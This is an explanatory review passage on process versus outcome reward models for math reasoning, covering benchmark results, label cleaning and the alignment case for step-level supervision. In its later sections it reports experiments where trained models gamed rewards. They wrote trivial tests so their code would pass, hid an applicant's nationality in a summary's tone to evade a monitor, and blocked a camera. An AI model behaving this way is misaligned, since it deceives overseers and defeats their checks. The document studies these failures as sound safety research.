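| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
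|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Critic model, same solutions | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |

With the new data, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels scored one point higher than the one trained on human labels in best-of-8, but 16 points lower at finding errors on ProcessBench. The best-of-8 result deserves less weight, because majority voting scored 66.2%, better than all four PRMs, and about two thirds of the one-point lead comes from a single benchmark, Minerva Math. The ProcessBench gap is widest on olympiad problems, even though the human labels cover only MATH. On GSM8K, the Monte Carlo model was better at finding errors, scoring 74.0 to the other model's 68.2, perhaps because continuations from a wrong step are less misleading when the problems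 are short and easy.

The explanation is that the tests define success differently. In best-of-8, any solution with the right final answer counts as correct, and Monte Carlo labels train a model to predict whether the final answer will be right. A PRM that detects a wrong step will give the solution a lower score even if the answer is right, which can only hurt the PRM in best-of-8. ProcessBench contains 94 solutions to MATH problems that have a wrong step but the right final answer. The model trained on human labels located the error in 50.0% of them, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data did so in 9.6%.

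The original Math-Shepherd PRM and several others also gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. *Lessons* concludes that these PRMs had drifted towards working like ORMs. In its tests, a 72-billion-parameter ORM given partial solutions averaged 38.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 31.5 for the original Math-Shepherd PRM.

These findings seem to conflict with Math-Shepherd's claim that its automatic data beat PRM800K on MATH. That claim was based on best-of-*N*, where Monte Carlo labels have the advantage just described. Math-Shepherd also offered two other explanations. Its dataset was about four times larger, and its solutions came from open models similar to the ones being ranked, whereas GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K. The second explanation fits the later evidence well. When *Lessons* ranked solutions from a Qwen model,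 whose solutions resembled neither dataset, Math-Shepherd's data did slightly worse than PRM800K. So the original claim can be right for the models it covered without showing that automatic labels are more accurate than human ones.

### Cleaning up the labels

*Lessons* proposes consensus filtering as a remedy. A critic model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, checks every solution that already has Monte Carlo labels, and the solution stays in the training set only if both methods place the first error at the same step. A completer can repair a mistake or make a new one later, while a critic model can misread the step itself. Because the two methods tend to fail for different reasons, their agreement is stronger evidence than either label alone.

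Filtering kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. The resulting PRM found errors much better than the one trained on the full set, and about as well as one trained on all the critic model's labels. The researchers then filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million and trained PRMs that averaged 73.5 (7 billion parameters) and 78.3 (72 billion) on ProcessBench. The smaller PRM also beat majority voting in best-of-8, by 67.6% to 66.2%. Cleaner data improved both ranking and error finding, which suggests that much of the apparent conflict between them came from bad labels.

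On the filtered data, hard labels derived from the continuations clearly outperformed soft ones, though there had been little difference before filtering. A soft label of 0.4 on a valid step penalises the step for being early in a difficult problem. In a separate experiment on the unfiltered data, the researchers raised the number of successful continuations a step needed to count as correct, and results got steadily worse. The best threshold was one success in eight, despite the wrong steps it lets through.

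Other groups have tried to avoid using a large critic model. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared Monte Carlo labels with ProcessBench's human annotations. The labels tend to place the first error too early on problems the completer rarely solves, because it fails even from correct steps. With strong completers, the labels often place the error too late on problems the completer usually solves, because it recovers from the first mistake and fails only after several.

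Their correction uses the completer's overall success rate on each problem. They train mostly on problems the completer usually solves, and they divide the soft labels of the steps just before an apparent error by that success rate, up to a maximum of 1. If a completer solves a problem 60% of the time both from scratch and after step 3, then step 3 has not lowered the chance of success and gets a label of 1. With a completer of only 1.5 billion parameters, these changes raised the ProcessBench F1 from 19.9 to 59.1. Xie and colleagues address the opposite problem, labels that are too high, by having a language model discard continuations that reach the right answer only by explicitly correcting the step. For one completer, this raised agreement with human labels from 61% to 71%.

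### How much room the two tests have left

Best-of-*N* scores on MATH now leave little room to distinguish reward models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, scores 87.1% by majority voting over eight samples, and at least one of the eight is right on 92.0% of problems. A perfect reward model could therefore improve on majority voting by only 4.9 points. In the *Lessons* experiments, a 72-billion-parameter PRM reached 88.7% and an ORM of the same size reached 88.5%.

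Results from 2026 show the same compression. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested several reward models on MATH-500. Qwen3-8B scored 79.2% with a single attempt. Its average score over sample sizes from 8 to 128 was 83.3% with their own PRM and 83.2% with a reward model trained only on outcomes. The older LLaMA3-70B gained more, going from 43.6% to 61.2%. MATH-500 can therefore still separate reward models when the generator is weak enough, but it is too easy to be informative for the strongest current models.

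Gan and colleagues also trained versions of their PRM on one kind of label at a time. Removing the human step labels lowered the best-of-*N* score on MATH-500 by only 0.2 points but the ProcessBench score by 9.6, so a comparison on MATH-500 alone would have suggested that the step labels added almost nothing. Outcome labels also helped the PRM find errors. It scored 65.8 on ProcessBench when trained on both kinds of label, 58.3 with step labels only and 56.2 with outcome labels only. However, the outcome labels were unusually clean because a language model had filtered out many doubtful cases.

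ProcessBench has more room, especially for PRMs. These are average F1 scores over its four parts:

| Model | Type | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (2024) | Critic model | 87.9 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash, extended thinking | Critic model | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2, extended thinking | Critic model | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.5, extended thinking | Critic model | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (2025) | PRM | 78.3 |
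| GPRM-14B | PRM | 75.8 |

The Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 figures come from *LSR-BEN* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents GPRM-14B, a PRM that writes an analysis of each step, with access to the later steps, before judging it. This makes it more like a critic model. It scores 79.3 on the MATH subset.

A small model from 2024 still has the highest score, which is odd because GPT-5.5 is far better at mathematics. Differences in prompting may explain some of this, and newer models may also apply a stricter standard than the annotators did. In 41.7% of the flawed solutions in Sun and colleagues' own benchmark of scientific and logical reasoning, GPT-5.5 without extended thinking reported an error before the first one the annotators had marked. Some of those reports could be correct. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that ProcessBench may contain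 wrong labels, particularly on olympiad problems, and the first three annotators all agreed on fewer than half of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions.

The 12 points between o1-mini and a perfect score are therefore partly room for improvement and partly disagreement about what counts as an error, and nobody has measured the proportions. PRMs have clearer room to improve, since they score about 10 points below the best critic model. There is much more room outside mathematics. On Sun and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini-3.8-flash averaged 64.4 and the best PRM averaged 37.4.

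## The alignment case for process-based training, and what training runs show

The results so far mostly concern using reward models to evaluate finished solutions. The alignment case for process supervision concerns using their scores to train a generator, which shapes its behaviour. Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a non-profit research organisation, set out much of this case in their 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. The essay and the papers by Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues provide four arguments: step feedback favours reasoning that people can follow, rewards conduct that people endorse instead of a proxy for it, removes the incentive to tamper with later feedback, and does not reduce performance.

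### Reasoning that people can follow

Uesato and colleagues expect process-based feedback to select for steps that people understand, because a person has to understand a step to rate it. Outcome-based training doesn't select for this, so it may produce a method nobody can follow if that is the easiest way to get a good result. Readable reasoning matters for safety because it gives overseers a chance to notice deception or manipulation behind a result that looks fine.

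Process-based training only works if the raters can follow the task. To improve a computer chip's layout, developers using outcome feedback need measurements such as power consumption and area, while those using process feedback need people who can judge each design decision. On harder tasks, those people would need help from AI systems. In a reply to the Ought essay, Ivan Vendrov also doubts that systems built from understandable parts stay understandable as they grow. He thinks he could predict the failures of a system optimised for a known outcome better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. If so, limited human supervision might be better used to specify the outcome.

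There is some evidence that outcome training produces less readable reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that was rewarded only for final answers and formatting. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek made the later R1 model's reasoning more readable without judging individual steps. It fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then added a reward for the share of words in the target language.

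### Trace error on GSM8K

Readable reasoning can still be wrong, so Uesato and colleagues measured final-answer error and trace error, which is how often solutions with correct final answers contain wrong steps. They trained a 70-billion-parameter generator on GSM8K by expert iteration, a form of reinforcement learning that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on the best of its own samples.

The researchers chose those samples in three ways. In final-answer training, they sampled 96 solutions per problem and kept those with the right answer. In ORM-based training, they kept the solution that the ORM scored highest. In PRM-based training, they sampled 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one that the PRM scored highest, and continued from that step.

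The generator also started from either a few-shot model, prompted with five worked examples, or a fine-tuned model, trained to imitate GSM8K's written solutions. Uesato and colleagues count this imitation as a form of process supervision. The table shows results when a reward model chose among 96 solutions at test time.

| Start | Training signal | Trace error (rater range) | Final-answer error |
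|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | Final answers | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) | 16.6% |
| Few-shot | ORM | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuned | No reinforcement learning | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuned | Final answers | 3.7% (0.5–6.9%) | 14.2% |
| Fine-tuned | ORM | 3.4% (0.0–6.8%) | 12.7% |
| Fine-tuned | PRM | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) | 12.9% |

An ORM chose the solutions in every row except the last, where a PRM did. The low end of each range counts an error only if both raters marked it, and the high end counts an error if either did. The ranges are wide, so the raters often disagreed.

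Starting from the fine-tuned generator, final-answer training reached a trace error of 3.7% and PRM-based training reached 3.8%. The trace errors for all three training signals were within 0.4 percentage points of one another, which is less than one solution out of the 200 that raters read for each model. The paper's summary misleadingly compares the 3.8% with 12.4%, which it calls the best trace error for a model trained directly on final answers, even though that model started from the few-shot prompt. Nobody ran PRM-based training from the few-shot prompt.

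The few-shot rows suggest that the training signal matters, since trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when an ORM replaced the final-answer check, although the rater ranges overlap even there. The final-answer check can miss faulty reasoning, as one solution from a few-shot model trained on final answers shows. Asked how many face masks a man uses in two days, the model correctly found that he uses 6 a day, then doubled this to get the right answer, 12, but gave the reason as "there are 2 days in a day".

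An ORM reduces this kind of error even though it also learns from final answers. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions matched human step labels on 85% of steps, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the final answer internally. Training on outcome labels therefore approximated process supervision on GSM8K, but they warn that this may not hold in other domains.

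### Endorsed conduct or another proxy

Developers can rarely write down everything they want as a training objective. Ought gives the example of instructing a system not to cause side effects that people would dislike if they understood them. Developers therefore reward measurable proxies, which cannot fully distinguish good results from results that only look good. A capable enough system might find it easier to raise the measurement by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the task. Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that a system is safe by construction if people understand every component and have good reasons to expect each one to do its job.

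The main objection is that a rater's approval is also a proxy. Steven Byrnes makes a version of this point in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023). He imagines an AI that alternates between thinking and printing a step as it designs a cheaper laser sensor for cars. The printed steps look like a process that people can supervise, but each is the outcome of hidden thinking that nobody has checked. Auditors who reward the best-looking steps will train the AI to print steps that look better than they are.

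Byrnes directs this criticism at a proposal by the AI-risk writer Holden Karnofsky, which allows hours of hidden thinking between steps. He thinks Ought's version relies instead on limiting hidden computation, which would leave less room for the problem. But Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that developers could almost always improve a given metric by training all the components together, and that the components would then lose their separate meanings. They expect strong commercial pressure to train them this way.

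A PRM adds another layer of approximation because a learned model replaces the human rater. On MATH, this partly reverses the argument for process-based training. Comparing a final answer with the reference is a poor test of reasoning, but a generator can do little to make a wrong answer pass. A PRM evaluates the reasoning but makes many mistakes, as the ProcessBench results show, and a generator can learn to exploit them during training. Uesato and colleagues allow for this by recommending, as a rule of thumb, outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists and process feedback elsewhere.

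### Tampering with later feedback

A system can raise its later rewards by changing how people or instruments will judge it. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise users' total satisfaction, which might steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, the reward for an action doesn't include any later gains from changing their preferences. The assistant could still influence those preferences, but training would not favour doing so.

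This argument depends on keeping later rewards from counting towards earlier actions, and step-level rewards alone do not ensure that. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compare two training objectives. Write *r* for the reward, *s*ᵢ for the situation at step *i*, and *a*ᵢ for the action taken there. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses actions to maximise current and future rewards together:

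$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) drops the sum and maximises only

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. Any planning the agent learns must therefore look sensible to the overseer.

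In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.1, and the code then earns 0.5 with thorough tests and 0.9 with trivial ones. Without discounting, ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests because they lead to a total of 1.0 rather than 0.6. For the tests, MONA counts only their own reward, which is 0.1 either way, so it doesn't favour trivial ones. In the experiment, ordinary training produced trivial tests and high rewards, but the code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Training with MONA produced lower rewards but better code, even though both methods used the same step rewards.

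In another experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It presented the same finances as reassuring for a Welsh teacher and worrying for an otherwise identical English one. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced this model's accuracy, whereas the MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

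These results support the narrow form of the tampering argument, which Byrnes also accepts. The evidence comes from a small language model on two-step tasks designed to reward cheating, and from a simple grid world in which agents that planned further ahead learned to block a camera. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. A model can still hard-code the expected test outputs or mislead the overseer about the action it proposes.

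The source of the approval also matters. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed model finish the task after each summary and rewarded the summary according to the result. The model being trained learned to influence the fixed model through the summary's tone, so the cheating returned even with myopic training. Monte Carlo step labels also score a step by what happens when a model continues from it. Farquhar and colleagues rule out Math-Shepherd's labelling method and similar ones for MONA, because MONA's approval must not depend on observed consequences.

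### The "negative alignment tax"

An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up by choosing a safer method. A high tax discourages adoption, while a method with a negative tax, one that is both safer and more capable, would appeal even to developers who care little about safety. Lightman and colleagues' evidence for a negative tax came only from selecting solutions, and training runs give weaker support for it.

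In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, PRM-based training did not produce more accurate final answers than ORM-based training. Their error rates were 12.9% and 12.7% when a reward model selected solutions, and 34.4% and 31.2% with a single answer per problem. The kind of supervision also made no noticeable difference on prealgebra problems from MATH, where error rates were all between 60% and 70%. The lack of a gain may be due to the PRM having human labels for only 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues' experiments suggest that a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

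The Math-Shepherd researchers did find a gain on MATH. They trained two generators with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using rewards from either their PRM or an ORM. These are the accuracies on the full test set, with one answer per problem:

| Generator | Before | ORM reward | PRM reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |

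The PRM's advantage is 1.7 points for Mistral-7B and 0.8 for LLaMA2-7B. On 5,000 problems, those are about 1.8 and 1.0 standard errors if the scores are treated as independent, so neither is conclusive alone. The PRM also led by a little over two points for both models on GSM8K, so a small real benefit is likely. Like Math-Shepherd's best-of-N results, these results support using more detailed rewards but provide little evidence about human judgement of steps. The study also did not measure trace error after training.

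The PRM stopped outperforming majority voting after the generator was trained with PPO. Before PPO, using the PRM to choose among 256 Mistral-7B solutions gave 37.3% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. After PPO, the PRM reached 41.1% and majority voting 42.3%. The researchers suggest that their original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved generator. The ORM also outperformed majority voting before PPO but not after.

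Even if the tax is negative on school mathematics, it could become large for more capable systems. Byrnes thinks it may be zero or negative now but expects it to be very high for AI capable of transforming society. His example is an AI that designs an aircraft and proposes asking a supplier about the temperature used to temper its bolts. An auditor would need to know the project almost as well as the AI does to recognise this as the most useful next step. He notes that his view assumes AI that is closer to human learning than to language models. Farquhar and colleagues see a similar cost. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant, and an overseer's approval would probably never have led to it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems.

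There is a theoretical limit to MONA's cost. If the approval equals the expected future reward from handing control to an expert with policy π, then MONA picks the action with the highest value *Q*_π(*s*, *a*), meaning the immediate reward plus what the expert would earn afterwards. A standard result then guarantees

$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s)\ge V_{\pi}(s)$$

so the trained agent earns at least as much as the expert from every state. The guarantee assumes perfect optimization and an overseer who can predict the expert's future rewards accurately without observing them.

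### Why DeepSeek abandoned PRMs

DeepSeek-R1 is the most prominent case of a laboratory trying PRMs and giving them up. Several DeepSeek researchers had helped create Math-Shepherd, but R1-Zero's reward for mathematics gave equal weight to a correct final answer, checked by a program, and correct formatting. During training, R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its final score on MATH-500 was 95.9%.

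*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for abandoning PRMs:

- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling does not scale.
- A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the generator finds ways to score well without reasoning well. Retraining the PRM to keep up takes extra computing and complicates the training process.

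The last reason applies equally to a learned ORM, and DeepSeek avoided both kinds of reward model for reasoning tasks. It did use learned reward models for general helpfulness and safety. In R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, after finding that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

DeepSeek describes its work with PRMs as a failed attempt but says this does not show that PRMs cannot work. R1-Zero does show that a large model can learn strong mathematical reasoning without step-level rewards, at least when its answers can be checked. This weakens the commercial case for process supervision, since a developer can get the performance without it. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance, which is a small counterexample to the negative alignment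 tax.

### Whether mathematics is a fair test

Mathematics may be unusually well suited to outcome supervision. Uesato and colleagues point out that a wrong step usually makes the right answer harder to reach, so training on answers tends to improve the steps as well. In other domains, bad conduct can improve the measured outcome, as when manipulation raises reported satisfaction. The loan experiment is a clear example, because the forbidden information made the decisions more accurate.

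Lightman and colleagues argue that MATH has more false positives than other domains would, but a domain with few false positives at first could still be more dangerous to train in. False positives in mathematics are mostly lucky accidents, and seeking them out would bring a generator little reward. By contrast, manipulation or discrimination can bring reward reliably, so reinforcement learning will tend to increase it. Even within mathematics, the link between sound steps and right answers seems weaker on hard problems, judging by the higher trace error that ProcessBench found on olympiad questions.

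MATH is an even poorer test of the tampering argument. A generator cannot change the reference answer or the program that checks its solution. It could at most write early steps that lead a PRM to misjudge later ones. A good result on MATH is therefore weak evidence about agents that can influence their overseers, and a poor result would not refute the argument for supervising them step by step.

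### Written reasoning and internal reasoning

All the process supervision described here acts on text. Uesato and colleagues caution that a written solution need not represent the model's internal reasoning, since most of the computation happens inside the network. A generator could compute an answer internally and then write valid steps that lead to it. A PRM would correctly score every step as valid, even though the model had not used those steps to reach the answer.

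For mathematics this may not matter much, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it. It matters more when overseers read the reasoning to learn why a model acted. In the loan experiment, the model's summaries discussed income, expenses and employment but never nationality, even though nationality was affecting the decision. Penalties from the monitor do not seem to have caused the omission. When the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, the model still left it out. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

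Rewarding the reasoning text can also make it less informative to overseers, because a model may learn to write what scores well and leave out what determines its answer.
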